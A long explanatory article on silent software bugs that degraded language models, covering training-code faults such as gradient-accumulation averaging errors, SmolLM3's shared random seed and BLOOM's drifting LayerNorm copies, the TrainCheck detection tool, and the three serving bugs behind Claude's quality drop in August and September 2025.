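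The remaining guess was that ChatGPT had looked up the wrong tokens. A commenter on Slashdot's *ChatGPT Goes Temporarily 'Insane' With Unexpected Outputs, Spooking Users* compared the fault to shifted columns in a spreadsheet. But the reported answers often began normally, whereas a shift in the list that converts numbers to text would have made them wrong from the first word. The model would also have kept working from the correct numbers, so the result would have been a kind of cipher. OpenAI's remark about numbers that map to tokens seems to support the guess, but OpenAI put the fault in the choice of numbers, which comes before the conversion to text.

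The Slashdot discussion also contains some evidence against a shifted token list. One commenter could still follow a garbled answer about whether dogs can eat Cheerios by replacing the strange words with more common ones of similar meaning. Neighbouring entries in a token list are not normally synonyms, so a shift would have made the answer impossible to follow.

A different lookup error would fit the statement. If each GPU searches its own part of the vocabulary for candidates, the software has to convert each candidate's position in that part to its position in the full vocabulary. A mistake in this conversion gives a valid number for an unrelated token. The mistake would have to be occasional, because otherwise no answer could have started well.

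The published facts are not enough to distinguish between these errors. The wrong scaling factor fits the text best, because the grammar mostly survived and the odd words were often somewhat related to the subject. A wrong position in the list is closest to OpenAI's wording.

Fast Company's *ChatGPT is behaving weirdly (and you’re probably reading too much into it)* reported the outside guess that held up best. Before OpenAI gave an explanation, Sasha Luccioni of Hugging Face suggested that an update to one component had set off a cascade that produced gibberish under some conditions. Luccioni also thought that one of several models inside ChatGPT might have failed, but nothing in OpenAI's account supports that.

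### Why users found it first

Three days after the nonsense answers, ChatGPT had an ordinary fault, an "elevated error rate". OpenAI's *ChatGPT error rate* (2024) records that the company put a fix in place ten minutes after announcing the problem and closed the incident within half an hour. Software can detect this kind of fault by counting failed requests, without understanding the replies.

The nonsense answers would not have raised that count, because the requests succeeded. A wrong token also takes no longer to compute than a right one. OpenAI has not published its monitoring data from that night, so we can only infer that its automated checks showed a healthy service. The first notice supports this inference, since it mentions reports of strange responses but no measurements. Gizmodo noted that this was an unusual notice for a page that normally covers outages and heavy traffic.

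Users could spot the nonsense by reading the answers, and there were a great many answers. If one reply in 10,000 were nonsense, a service sending ten million replies a day would produce 1,000 bad ones. A person who saw just one could not be sure where the fault lay. One developer quoted by Inquirer Technology wondered whether the problem was at OpenAI or at their own end. Screenshots posted on Reddit and X showed users that others had the same problem. Claude's stray Thai and Chinese characters in 2025 were similarly easy to spot.

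Willie Agnew, an AI researcher at the University of Washington, told Fast Company that if a small update could be visibly broken and still pass all of OpenAI's internal tests, the foundations of evaluation were in question. This is a fair criticism of how OpenAI released the change, but it applies less to tests of the model itself, because evaluations run on unaffected GPUs would have given normal results however many questions they contained. OpenAI has not said whether it tried the new kernels on every configuration before release.

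By late 2025, OpenAI's Codex team was looking for differences of this kind. It changed the feedback command so engineers could trace a reported conversation to the exact hardware that produced it. According to Tibo, the team also ran evaluations on each type of hardware, found slightly worse performance on some older machines and took them out of service.

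## Errors in widely shared training code

The 2019 reversed-reward bug was in one team's own code and spoiled one run. Most developers now train models with the same few open-source libraries, so a mistake in one library can reach many projects. If the mistake only makes each model somewhat worse, it can go unnoticed for years, because hardly anyone has a correctly trained copy to compare with.

### An average of averages

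At each step, training code uses a batch of texts to compute a gradient, the list of directions in which to move the weights. Large batches give more reliable gradients but may not fit in a GPU's memory. Gradient accumulation gets around this limit by splitting the batch into micro-batches, processing them one at a time, and adding up their gradients before updating the weights. Four micro-batches of eight texts should have the same effect as one batch of 32.

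Hugging Face's *Fixing Gradient Accumulation* (2024) gives the correct loss for the whole batch:

loss = (sum of the losses of all tokens in all micro-batches) / (number of those tokens)

Both totals exclude padding, the filler added to make texts the same length. The faulty code averaged the loss within each micro-batch and then averaged those averages. The two methods give the same result when every micro-batch has the same number of non-padding tokens, but that number varies because texts differ in length.

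Suppose one micro-batch has 10 tokens with a mean loss of 3 and another has 90 tokens with a mean loss of 1. The correct mean loss per token is (30 + 90)/100 = 1.2, but the faulty code averages the two means and gets (3 + 1)/2 = 2. The gradient is also wrong. Every token should have a weight of 1/100, but the faulty code gives each token in the short micro-batch a weight of 1/2 × 1/10 = 1/20 and each token in the long one 1/2 × 1/90 = 1/180. A token in the short micro-batch therefore counts nine times as much as one in the long micro-batch, so training gives short texts too much weight relative to long ones.

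Unsloth's *Bugs in LLM Training* (2024), by the developers of a library for adapting existing models, includes a proof that the faulty loss is always higher than the correct one. The proof assumes that every text has the same total loss, which makes the loss per token higher in short texts. Without that assumption, the faulty loss can be higher or lower than the correct one. If the mean losses in the example are swapped, the correct loss is 2.8, but the faulty code still gives 2.0.

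People found the error because the loss was too high in practice. According to Unsloth, someone it names only as Zhaofeng discovered the problem in 2021, and Benjamin Marie rediscovered it in October 2024. They showed that training with gradient accumulation gave a higher loss than training on the full batch. Unsloth repeated the test with batches of 16 texts, processed all at once or in micro-batches of eight, four, two or one. The loss rose with the number of micro-batches.

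When Unsloth removed the division by the number of tokens, the loss curves for all the batch sizes coincided, so the fault had to be in the denominator. Researchers had already seen the gap between gradient accumulation and full-batch training persist when they added the gradients in a more precise number format, which counted against the popular explanation that rounding errors were building up. Unsloth's developers also found that accumulation with the faulty code left the trained weights about three to four times as far from the full-batch weights as rounding alone would have.

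Running the same training with two settings that should give the same result was enough to reveal this error, even without knowing the correct loss. Still, the general fix came about three years after Zhaofeng discovered the error.

Each model in Transformers, Hugging Face's widely used library, had a default loss function that averaged over the tokens it received. The library's training program called this function separately for each micro-batch, so the function never had the token count for the whole batch. Hugging Face says only that the issue had been there "for some time", and that it shipped a fix within 24 hours. The program now counts the tokens in the whole batch first and divides the summed loss by that count. Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* explains that this count must match the number of tokens the model is asked to predict, which excludes the first token of a text.

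Other libraries had the same fault. *PyTorch, Gradient Accumulation, and the dreaded lack of reproducability* (muellerzr, 2024) describes Unsloth's findings as critical issues in most training frameworks. *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (Limozin, Durech and colleagues, 2026) found that verl had the error until November 2025. Two others, OpenRLHF and Llama-Factory, still had it in the spring of 2026, more than four years after the first discovery. All three also made the mistake across GPUs, where each GPU averaged over its own share of the batch before the software averaged the results.

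Limozin and colleagues trace the error to pretraining code. Pretraining software joins texts end to end to fill every batch, so all micro-batches have the same number of tokens and averaging their averages gives the correct result. Developers later reused this formula for training on example instructions and responses, where it is wrong because the examples vary in length. The formula itself had not changed, so a reviewer who compared the new code with the old would have found no difference.

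Reinforcement learning has a similar problem, but the right answer is less clear because its algorithms differ in how they average over long and short responses. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a catalogue of faults in reinforcement learning software, lists a length bias in Hugging Face's TRL library and advises users to choose the averaging rule explicitly.

### How much the faults cost

Limozin and colleagues measured the damage by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open mathematics model, on about 46,000 problems with worked solutions. They used OpenRLHF, which contained the averaging error and depended on DeepSpeed, a Microsoft library with a separate fault. They fixed the faults one at a time, trained each version three times and averaged the scores over six tests. As a check, they ran the same training in a corrected version of verl, which does not use DeepSpeed.

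| Training code | Average score |
|---|---|
| OpenRLHF with both faults | 48.3 |
| Averaging corrected | 49.1 |
| DeepSpeed corrected | 53.4 |
| Both corrected | 54.0 |
| verl | 53.8 |

Correcting only the average raised the score by 0.8 points, about as much as scores varied between repeated runs. The most widely publicised training bug of 2024 therefore did little harm in this experiment, though it may do more where text lengths vary more.

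The DeepSpeed fault lowered scores by about five points. It affected users who saved GPU memory by keeping the optimiser, the code that turns gradients into changes to the weights, in the computer's main memory. The software has to copy the gradients there after every micro-batch. A change in September 2024 put the copy instruction in a branch of the code that ran only for the first micro-batch in each update, so the optimiser never received the gradients from the others. With eight micro-batches per update, the model would learn from an eighth of the texts it processed.

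As with the starting loss of gpt-oss-20b, the symptom was in the logs, but only someone who knew the correct size of the gradient would have seen that it was too small. According to the note to DeepSpeed's *Fix zero 1 and 2 CPU-offloaded gradient norm*, a developer had already pointed out the mistake in a comment on the original change, but it wasn't fixed until the spring of 2026.

The faults distorted published research. Developers usually train a reasoning model on worked solutions, then with reinforcement learning. Several papers proposed mixing the two and reported better results than the standard order. The new methods ran in verl, but the baseline's training on worked solutions ran on the faulty software. Limozin and colleagues repeated the standard order with correct code, and the resulting model averaged 57.0 on six mathematics tests, compared with 53.2 for the best published mixed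 method.

Part of the gap came from a low learning rate (the size of each change to the weights) rather than from bugs. The baseline used for comparison with the method that scored 53.2 had a learning rate ten times lower than the one other teams used. With either the bugs or the low learning rate, the baseline trained normally and got a believable score, and a researcher with a new method has little reason to investigate why the old one did badly. Earlier papers had also reported that another model, Llama-3.1-8B, could not follow the full instructions in the prompt, and so gave it simpler ones. After correct training, it followed the full instructions without trouble, so the software probably caused the earlier failures.

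### The same random numbers on two chips

A bug in the code that splits a model across GPUs nearly spoiled SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model that Hugging Face trained on 11 trillion tokens. Training used 384 GPUs for nearly a month. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) describes the bug and includes the corrected code.

The previous model, SmolLM2, had 1.7 billion weights and fitted on a single GPU during training. SmolLM3 did not, so the developers split each copy of it across two GPUs using tensor parallelism. Hugging Face's *The Technology Behind BLOOM Training* explains the method for a typical layer, which multiplies its input X by a matrix A, applies a simple function f to each resulting number and multiplies the result by another matrix B. One GPU holds half the columns of A and the matching half of the rows of B, and the other GPU holds the rest. Each GPU computes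 with its own halves, and the sum of their results is the output of the whole layer:

f(XA)B = f(XA₁)B₁ + f(XA₂)B₂

Training starts from random weights, which a computer generates from a number called the seed. The same seed always gives the same sequence of numbers. Hugging Face's training library, Nanotron, used the same seed for both GPUs. In the layer above, A₂ would start as a copy of A₁, and B₂ as a copy of B₁. The two halves would compute the same numbers and receive the same updates, so they would stay identical, and the layer could do no more than a layer half as wide.

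Hugging Face says that SmolLM3's starting weights were correlated, which made training less efficient. It does not say whether the halves of the model stayed identical, but that would fit the developers' observation that the model, with 3 billion weights, performed like a much smaller one.

The run went smoothly for two days, with the loss falling and test scores rising. At about 1 trillion tokens, the developers compared the scores with those of saved versions of SmolLM2 from the same stages of training. The new model scored worse, although it was nearly twice as large and was trained on better data.

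SmolLM3's developers suspected tensor parallelism because they had already tested almost every other difference between the two projects. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model with SmolLM3's design and data, once with tensor parallelism and once without. The version with it had a higher loss and lower scores, and comparing the two versions' weights led them to the seed. The fix adds each GPU's position in the group to the seed, so that every GPU draws different random numbers. When they repeated the runs with this fix, the results with and without tensor parallelism matched. They fixed the bug within a day of discovering the gap.

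The developers had run many small experiments before the main run, and none had exposed the fault, even though some were at full size and also used tensor parallelism. The results made sense because an experiment that compares two data mixtures can still pick the better one when both versions have the same fault.

Hugging Face restarted the run from the beginning, discarding training on 1 trillion of the planned 11 trillion tokens. That training had taken about two days on 384 GPUs (roughly 18,000 GPU-hours). Continuing the original run would probably have produced a model that matched SmolLM2 but used almost twice the compute.

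The developers caught this fault through test scores only because they had a good reference to compare them with. Test scores did not reveal another bug in the same project. When the team later trained SmolLM3 to hold conversations, the data code deleted the system message, which sets the model's role, from every training example. The developers found the bug when they asked the model to act as characters such as a pirate and it ignored the request. Correcting the data did not change the scores.

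### The copies that drifted apart in BLOOM

BLOOM-176B, an open model with 176 billion weights, was trained with a bug in its optimiser that did not show in the loss curve and that even a comparison of scores might have missed. Hugging Face and its partners trained the model on 384 GPUs between March and July 2022. They had spent months on an earlier model of 104 billion weights, which failed because its 16-bit number format could not hold large values. For BLOOM they switched to BF16, a format with a wider range, and to a new optimiser written for it. *The Technology Behind BLOOM Training* credits BF16, probably rightly, with turning a potential nightmare into a relatively smooth process, and shows the loss curve as evidence.

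*Training with Confidence* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) traces the error to gradient clipping, which shrinks gradients that are too large. Tensor parallelism splits the large matrices across GPUs, but each GPU keeps a full copy of some small layers, and the copies must stay identical. The small layers include the LayerNorm layers, which rescale the numbers passed between larger layers and hold less than 1% of the weights. Because of the bug, the optimiser clipped the gradients of the unsplit layers on the first GPU only. The other GPUs applied the unclipped gradients, so the copies drifted apart.

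The loss stayed normal, presumably because the rest of the model adapted to the mismatched copies during training. The damage appears when someone merges the parts into one file, which has room for only one version of each layer. Jiang and colleagues reproduced the bug in a small language model. After merging, its validation loss was 1.1% too high at 2,000 training steps and 3.1% too high at 4,000.

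The BLOOM developers noticed the problem by luck after 10 days, while investigating another error. If nobody had noticed it during training, they would have found out only when they tried to assemble the finished model. The figures for the repair are inconsistent. In their talk slides, Jiang and colleagues give four more days. In their paper, they give 12 days for diagnosing and resolving the problem, and elsewhere mention nine days spent merging the weights and limiting the damage.

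The same optimiser had another silent fault that lasted until 2026. DeepSpeed's *Fix BF16_Optimizer last-microbatch grad leak under ZeRO-1* describes how, in some configurations, the software averaged the gradients across GPUs before adding those from the last micro-batch. The missing share of the gradient was (N − 1)/N × 1/k for N GPUs and k micro-batches, or 22% with eight GPUs and four micro-batches.

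### Learning the rules of a healthy run

Loss curves often fail to reveal such faults, and people do not always react when a curve does show a problem. According to Jiang and colleagues, the loss of BloombergGPT, a financial language model, stopped improving for seven days before its developers noticed. They also collected 88 silent training errors with known causes from public reports. User code and training frameworks each accounted for 32%, and most of the rest were in numerical operations, hardware and compilers. A tool that checks for only one kind of error would therefore miss most of them.

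Their own tool, TrainCheck, presented at the systems conference OSDI in July 2025, looks for broken rules instead. The loss varies randomly, but many rules should hold throughout training. For example, a call to the optimiser should change the weights, and copies of a layer should be equal. Few developers would write hundreds of such rules and keep them up to date, so TrainCheck learns them from programs known to work, such as a library's official tutorials.

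TrainCheck first runs a working program and records the function calls and the changes to the model and optimiser. For each block of weights, it stores only a hash, a short value that changes if any number in the block changes. It then uses these records to fill in a small set of templates. One template requires two values to be equal, and a second requires one event to happen during another. Others concern the order, inputs and outputs of function calls. Each completed template is a possible rule, which TrainCheck tests against the recordings.

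Most possible rules hold only some of the time, so TrainCheck looks for a condition that separates the cases where a rule holds from those where it fails, and discards the rule if it finds none. In the BLOOM case, the candidate rule was that a block of weights should be equal on different GPUs. This is false for every matrix that the software splits, and in the recordings the rule failed 38 times for each time it held. A method that kept only rules with few exceptions would have dropped it. The equal blocks were all labelled as unsplit, so TrainCheck narrowed the rule to unsplit weights, which must be equal across the GPUs that share a model.

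TrainCheck learned this rule from the example program running on two GPUs, although BLOOM needed hundreds and used a different number format and optimiser. When Jiang and colleagues reproduced the BLOOM fault, the faulty clipping first took effect in the second training step, and TrainCheck reported the mismatch in the third. It can detect the mismatch this early because the comparison is exact, so a difference of one hundred-millionth in a single number changes the fingerprint. Only the LayerNorm weights broke the rule, so the researchers knew where to look.

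In a test on 20 real silent errors, including BLOOM's, the error-detection tool TrainCheck caught 18, each within one training step of the fault taking effect. It identified the exact cause in 10 of these cases and came close in the other eight. Detectors that monitor loss, accuracy and gradient size caught two errors, both of which had stopped the model from learning entirely. A tool that checks matrix dimensions caught one. TrainCheck also helped to find six previously undiagnosed errors.

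TrainCheck may not catch 90% of all silent errors, because the researchers chose errors they could reproduce and learned the rules for each from official examples for the library concerned. When they drew five tutorials at random instead, the average detection rate for the 18 errors was 76%. One of these errors was in a feature that only one of the 15 available DeepSpeed tutorials used, so a random draw would usually contain no example of it.

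TrainCheck's false alarms are manageable but not rare. In one case, 48 of the 100 violations it reported were irrelevant, many because the rules required a function the model did not use. Checking also slows training, so the researchers selected about 100 rules from some 3,000. With these rules, the slowdown on realistic programs was usually less than 2%.

### What rule-checking cannot see

TrainCheck missed a miscalculated step count that stopped training too early. It does not track ordinary numbers such as step counts, since doing so would slow the program too much. It also missed a fault in a function that saves the model, where the damaged data existed only in a temporary variable. It cannot inspect compiler-optimised code or components written in languages other than Python, including many of the fastest numerical kernels.

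The tool would probably have missed the averaging error too, because a fingerprint can show only that two values differ, not that a loss of 2.0 should have been 1.2. Before October 2024, Hugging Face's training program also contained the faulty average, so a tool that learned from Hugging Face's tutorials would have recorded the error as normal behaviour.

TrainCheck would have had a better chance of catching the seed error in SmolLM3. One of its templates requires an input to be different in every call, which could express the rule that each GPU needs its own seed. The 18 errors it caught included a similar one, in which several data-loading processes shared a seed and fetched identical data. But TrainCheck would have had to learn the rule from a program that set the seeds correctly, and Nanotron did not set them correctly at the time.

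## Three serving bugs that degraded Claude in August and September 2025

In August and September 2025, three bugs in Anthropic's serving software made Claude give some users worse answers. The bugs didn't damage Claude's weights, so fixing the software was enough, whereas the faults in SmolLM3 and BLOOM had damaged the models themselves. Finding the bugs was harder than fixing them. Users complained for weeks, but their reports seemed to contradict each other because the bugs overlapped.

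Anthropic runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs. Customers use it through Anthropic's own apps and programming interface (API) or through two cloud services, Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud's Vertex AI. The answers should be equally good everywhere, but each type of chip needs its own optimised code, so engineers have to check every change on every platform. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that Philipp Schmid of Google DeepMind wondered whether the flexibility of using several types of chip was worth the slower development and worse customer experience.

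Anthropic published its postmortem on 17 September. The table gives the main facts from it.

| Bug | Models | Dates in 2025 | Share of requests | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routing | Sonnet 4 | 5 August to 4 September | 0.8%, rising to 16% in the worst hour | Corrected routing rules |
| Output corruption | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | 25 to 28 August (Opus), 25 August to 2 September (Sonnet 4) | Not published | Rollback |
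| Token selection | Haiku 3.5, possibly Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 | 25 or 26 August to 4 September (Haiku 3.5) or 12 September (Opus 3) | Not published | Rollback, then a new selection method |

### Short requests on long-context servers

A model's context window is the largest number of tokens it can take in at once. In early August, Anthropic was preparing to offer Sonnet 4 with a 1-million-token window and had configured some servers for this. From 5 August, a routing error sent about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests to these servers, although the requests were short and should have gone to the ordinary servers.

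The long-context servers accepted the short requests but gave worse answers, and Anthropic does not say why. A Hacker News commenter discussing Anthropic's postmortem guessed that these servers saved memory by compressing or discarding some of what the model stores about earlier text. That would be a natural design for very long requests, but nothing in the postmortem confirms it.

On 29 August, Anthropic made a routine change to load balancing, which spreads requests across servers. The change unintentionally sent many more short requests to the long-context servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong type of server, twenty times the original share.

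Anthropic's routing is also "sticky", so the server that answers a request usually gets the follow-ups too. Stickiness concentrates the same number of bad answers in fewer conversations. Suppose that 16% of requests are misrouted and every conversation has 20 requests. If the software routed each request independently, 97% of conversations would contain at least one bad answer, with an average of about three. If routing were perfectly sticky, every answer would be bad in 16% of conversations, and the other 84% would be normal. Users with the bad conversations would reasonably conclude that Claude had become much worse, while most other users would not have seen the problem.

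About 30% of people who made requests through Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, during the period had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. Commenters on Hacker News disagreed about how bad this was. One thought a single degraded message was "basically nothing", and another called 30% of users "a huge bug". Both could be right, because the figure counts a user with one misrouted message the same as a user with a hundred, and Anthropic has not published the full distribution of misrouted messages per user. A third commenter complained that the 30% referred to all Claude Code users, including people who hadn't used it at the time. The sentence quoted in the discussion did not limit the figure to active users, but the postmortem now does.

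Misrouting was much rarer on the cloud services. The misrouted share peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% on Vertex AI. One commenter who used Claude Code through Vertex AI had never noticed a problem, which fits these figures.

Anthropic deployed a fix on 4 September. *Model output quality* (2025), the status page for the incident, listed the bug as resolved in a notice posted early on 9 September. But according to the postmortem, the rollout finished on 16 September for Anthropic's own platform and Vertex AI, and on 18 September for Bedrock. Some requests may therefore have been misrouted after Anthropic had declared the bug resolved.

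### Thai greetings in English answers

On 25 August, Anthropic misconfigured the TPU servers behind its own API. As a result, a performance optimisation occasionally gave a high probability to a token that should have been very unlikely. A user who asked a question in English might see the Thai word for "hello" in the middle of the answer, and a programmer might get code with an obvious syntax error.

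Top-p sampling could not keep these tokens out, because the fault had given them high probabilities.

Anthropic noticed a problem in its largest models fairly quickly. IsDown's *Outage in Anthropic* (2025) reproduces a status notice of 29 August, which states that Opus 4.1 had given some users "lower intelligence, malformed responses or issues with tool calling". The notice attributes this to an update to the inference stack, the software that runs the model. It was probably about the output corruption bug, since the models and dates match, though it doesn't mention foreign characters. Simon Willison, an independent developer who writes about language models, wrote in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* that the problem lasted 56.5 hours for Opus 4.1. He found the notice remarkable because complaints about declining quality often turn out to be unfounded.

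According to the postmortem, the corruption of Opus 4 ended on 28 August, but in its 29 August notice Anthropic said it was still rolling back the change for that model. Anthropic doesn't explain why Sonnet 4 kept the faulty configuration until 2 September, five days after Opus 4.1 had recovered. The routing error was also affecting Sonnet 4 at the time, so complaints about it would not have clearly indicated a second cause.

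After the rollback, Anthropic added a test for unexpected characters to its deployment process. This kind of test is easy to run because a program can look for Thai letters in answers to English prompts without judging whether the answers are good. The test would miss a stray English word or a missing bracket in code.

### The top token that disappeared in December 2024

The token-selection bug began with a fix for an older problem. Anthropic splits each Claude model across tens of chips or more. Because the probabilities for the next token are spread across these chips, the software has to combine and sort them before applying top-p sampling.

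In December 2024, Anthropic discovered that its TPU code occasionally dropped the most probable token at temperature 0, when it should always choose that token. Engineers added a workaround for this case. They did not find the cause, a mismatch between two number formats, until August 2025.

Anthropic's models compute the probabilities in bf16, the same 16-bit format that BLOOM's developers chose. Ho (2025), in *Control MXU Floating Point Precision*, explains that bf16 covers the same range as the ordinary 32-bit format but is much coarser. The next number after 1 in bf16 is 1.0078125, and 1.00390625 rounds down to 1. The gaps between smaller numbers are smaller but still large enough to matter. Two tokens with probabilities of 0.4012 and 0.4005 both become 0.400390625 in bf16, so they tie when compared in that format, even though the first is more probable when they are compared in 32 bits.

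Anthropic's code specified 16-bit arithmetic, but the TPU sometimes used 32 bits. The part of the chip that does this arithmetic works natively in 32 bits, so XLA, the compiler that translates the program into TPU instructions, can save time by doing some operations at that precision. The compiler setting `xla_allow_excess_precision` permits this and is on by default.

The extra precision makes each of those operations more accurate than the programmers requested, but it can cause errors when the program compares a 32-bit result with a 16-bit one. Suppose, as a simplified example, that one step finds the highest probability in 32 bits, 0.4012, and the next step keeps only tokens whose 16-bit probability is at least that high. The top token's 16-bit value is 0.4004, so the program discards it. In Anthropic's code, operations that should have identified the same token as the most probable sometimes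 gave different results, and the program dropped the top token from consideration.

On 11 August 2025, engineers added a small test program that reproduced the mismatch. It showed that the compiler was working as designed and that the December bug came from a wrong assumption in Anthropic's code. The engineers then rewrote the sampling code to keep precision consistent and to handle tokens near the top-p threshold better. They also removed the workaround, because they believed they had fixed the cause of the missing token.

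The postmortem dates the release of the new code to 25 August in its summary of the bug and to 26 August in its detailed account. The later date is more likely, because its timeline mentions deployments on both days and the one on the 25th caused the output corruption. The status page also dates the start of this bug to 26 August.

### Approximate top-k

Without the workaround, the most probable token began to disappear again, this time because of a fault in approximate top-k, a shortcut for finding the k largest numbers in a list. Anthropic used it to find the most probable tokens quickly.

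A TPU does most of its arithmetic in units that multiply matrices, but ranking numbers has to run on a different unit with far less computing power. In *Faster Approx. Top-K*, Samaga, Yerram and colleagues (2025) timed searches for the largest 2% of the numbers inside a layer of Google's Gemma 2 9B model on one type of TPU. Compared with the matrix multiplication that produced the numbers, an exact search took 27 times as long and an approximate search took nine times as long.

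Chern, Hechtman and colleagues designed the shortcut at Google and described it in *TPU-KNN* (2022). The software divides the list into bins and keeps only the largest number in each bin. It then sorts the numbers it kept and returns the k largest of them. Here is an invented example with eight tokens in four bins.

| Bin | Probabilities in the bin | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50, 0.01 | 0.50 |
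| 2 | 0.20, 0.15 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.08, 0.02 | 0.08 |
| 4 | 0.03, 0.01 | 0.03 |

For k = 3, an exact search returns the tokens with probabilities 0.50, 0.20 and 0.15. The approximate search returns the 0.08 token instead of the 0.15 token, because the 0.15 token shares a bin with a more probable one.

More bins make such collisions rarer. The accuracy measure is recall, the share of the true top k that the search returns. If the top k tokens fall into L bins at random, Chern and colleagues' formula gives an expected recall of

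((L − 1)/L)ᵏ⁻¹

This is the chance that a given top token shares its bin with no other top token. It slightly understates the accuracy, because one token always survives a collision. The documentation of JAX, the Google library that provides the operation, gives a default target of 95%. For k = 40, the formula requires about 760 bins, so the software sorts only about 760 numbers even if the vocabulary has 200,000 tokens.

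The errors mostly affect less probable tokens. With 760 bins, the search has a 5% chance of losing the 40th most probable token, because any of the 39 more probable tokens could be in its bin. The chance of losing the second most probable is about 0.13%. A single most probable token is never lost, because no other number in its bin or in the final sort is as large. If two tokens tie for first place, the search may return either, but they are equally probable.

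Approximate top-k therefore cannot drop the top token when it works correctly. Anthropic's engineers wrote a short program that gave wrong results on a TPU and correct results on a CPU, and sent it to the team that had developed the algorithm. The fault was in XLA, which translated correct code into incorrect TPU instructions, so a reviewer could have missed it even after reading all of Anthropic's sampling code.

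The operation sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only for certain model configurations and batch sizes (the number of requests that the chips process together). Its behaviour also changed with the operations that ran before and after it, and with whether debugging tools were on. Samaga and colleagues explain that software for these chips often combines neighbouring operations into a single kernel to save time. A change next to the faulty operation can therefore lead the compiler to produce different instructions for the operation itself, which may be why its behaviour varied.

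This made the bug hard to isolate. Gu and colleagues' study of serving errors found that developers most often switched settings on and off or reduced the problem to a small test program, with each method used in more than 60% of the cases. Both methods change the program around the fault, which in this case could make the symptom disappear.

### What a missing token does to an answer

Suppose the model gives one token a probability of 0.90, another 0.06, and all the others a combined 0.04. If the first token disappears, the software rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1. The second token's probability rises from 0.06 to 0.60, and the others together rise from 0.04 to 0.40.

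A missing token does the most harm where it had nearly all the probability. Losing a synonym with a probability of 0.35 barely matters if another has 0.33, but if a closing bracket has a probability of 0.999, every replacement has a probability of at most 0.001. Code and arithmetic contain many tokens this predictable. The software chooses between individual tokens, not whole responses, although The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* described the bug as selecting lower-quality responses too often.

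Even a rare fault can affect many answers. If it corrupted one token in 1,000 (an invented rate, since Anthropic has not published one), about 39% of 500-token answers would contain at least one bad token (1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰). More than three quarters of those answers would contain only one. A 20,000-token coding session would contain about 20 bad tokens.

Anthropic first observed the bug in Haiku 3.5 and rolled back the new code for that model on 4 September. It later noticed complaints from Opus 3 users that were consistent with the same bug, and rolled back the code for that model on 12 September. Engineers investigated extensively but could not reproduce the bug on Sonnet 4. They rolled back the code for that model too, as a precaution.

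During the investigation, Anthropic also found that exact top-k was no longer too slow to use. It switched to the exact method and moved some more operations to 32-bit precision, at a small loss of efficiency. The new method slightly changes which tokens fall inside the top-p threshold, so a few customers may have to adjust their top-p setting. If Anthropic had measured the exact method's speed earlier, it might have dropped the approximate method before the compiler fault did any harm.

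The December workaround had hidden that fault for about eight months because it kept the top token from going missing, whether the cause was the precision mismatch or the compiler. When the engineers found one cause that fully explained what they had seen in December, they had no sign of another. Removing the workaround was reasonable, since code that compensates for a problem that no longer exists can cause problems of its own. However, Anthropic did not really test whether the problem was gone until it removed the workaround for its users.

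### Why the checks did not catch the bugs

The three bugs got past Anthropic's normal checks. Before releasing a change widely, the company runs benchmarks, safety evaluations and performance measurements, engineers try the model by hand, and a small "canary" group gets the change first.

The evaluations missed the misrouting partly because they were noisy. Suppose that a working model scores 80% on a benchmark and that every misrouted request scores zero, which is much worse than most users described. With 0.8% of requests misrouted, the average falls to 79.4%, and normal variation hides a difference that small unless the benchmark is very large. Anthropic's plan to run evaluations continuously on its production systems to catch errors like this one also suggests that the earlier evaluations may not have gone through the faulty router.

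Another reason was that Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. If a bad token causes a syntax error, a coding agent can run the program, read the error message and correct the line. A benchmark that scores only the finished program records a success, even though the user sees a slower session with mistakes that Claude did not make the week before.

Anthropic's privacy rules also slowed the work. Its internal controls limit how and when engineers can look at users' conversations, especially those that users have not submitted as feedback, so engineers could not freely read the bad answers people were complaining about. A commenter on Hacker News questioned whether the company's terms of service impose such a limit. Another replied that internal rules could keep debugging teams out of the data even if someone at the company has the right to see it, which is closer to what Anthropic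 describes.

The controls protect users from having employees read their conversations, and giving engineers free access would sacrifice much of that protection for faster debugging. Software that checks answers automatically and reports only totals is a partial alternative. It could have counted unexpected Thai characters without showing anyone a conversation, but it would have been less useful for the routing error, which made answers worse but left no single visible defect to count.

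Because the bugs overlapped and each caused different symptoms at different rates on different platforms, the complaints looked like random variation. When complaints rose sharply on 29 August, Anthropic didn't immediately connect them with the load-balancing change, because it regarded that change as routine and had no good way to match complaints to recent releases.

Todd Underwood, Anthropic's head of reliability, had explained how to tell whether a model or the systems that run it are at fault in *The One With AI and Todd Underwood*, a Google podcast episode recorded before the bugs. If a new model is bad from the start, the problem is probably the model itself, but if a model that worked well for weeks suddenly gets worse along with five others, the problem is probably in the systems that run them. Late August was a clear example of the second case, since up to five Claude models got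 worse within about two days. But this rule only works if someone can measure the decline, and Anthropic's evaluations did not show it.

### More evaluations or more exact tests

Besides fixing the bugs, Anthropic said it had developed evaluations that distinguish more reliably between working and broken versions of the software. It also said it would run quality evaluations continuously in production and build better tools for investigating users' reports without weakening their privacy. It asked users to keep sending feedback through the `/bug` command in Claude Code or the thumbs-down button in its apps, because detailed reports had helped it isolate the bugs.

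Mike Hearn, a software developer quoted by InfoQ, thought the plan relied too heavily on evaluations. He was most struck by the apparent absence of unit tests, which check a small piece of code against a known correct result. The program that Anthropic published to demonstrate the compiler bug only printed its output, so a person had to read the numbers to spot the error.

Hearn's criticism is strongest for the compiler bug because, unlike most prompts, a search for the largest number in a list has a correct answer. A test could generate random lists, run the search on a TPU at each batch size in use and check that the result always includes the largest number. It would need no language model or statistics, and a single failure would prove that something was broken.

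Such a test might still have missed this fault, because whether the fault appeared depended on the surrounding operations. A search that works in a small test program could fail inside the full sampling code. It would be safest to run the check in the finished production program, comparing the selected tokens with the original probabilities. This would slow the program, but the software could check only a small sample of requests.

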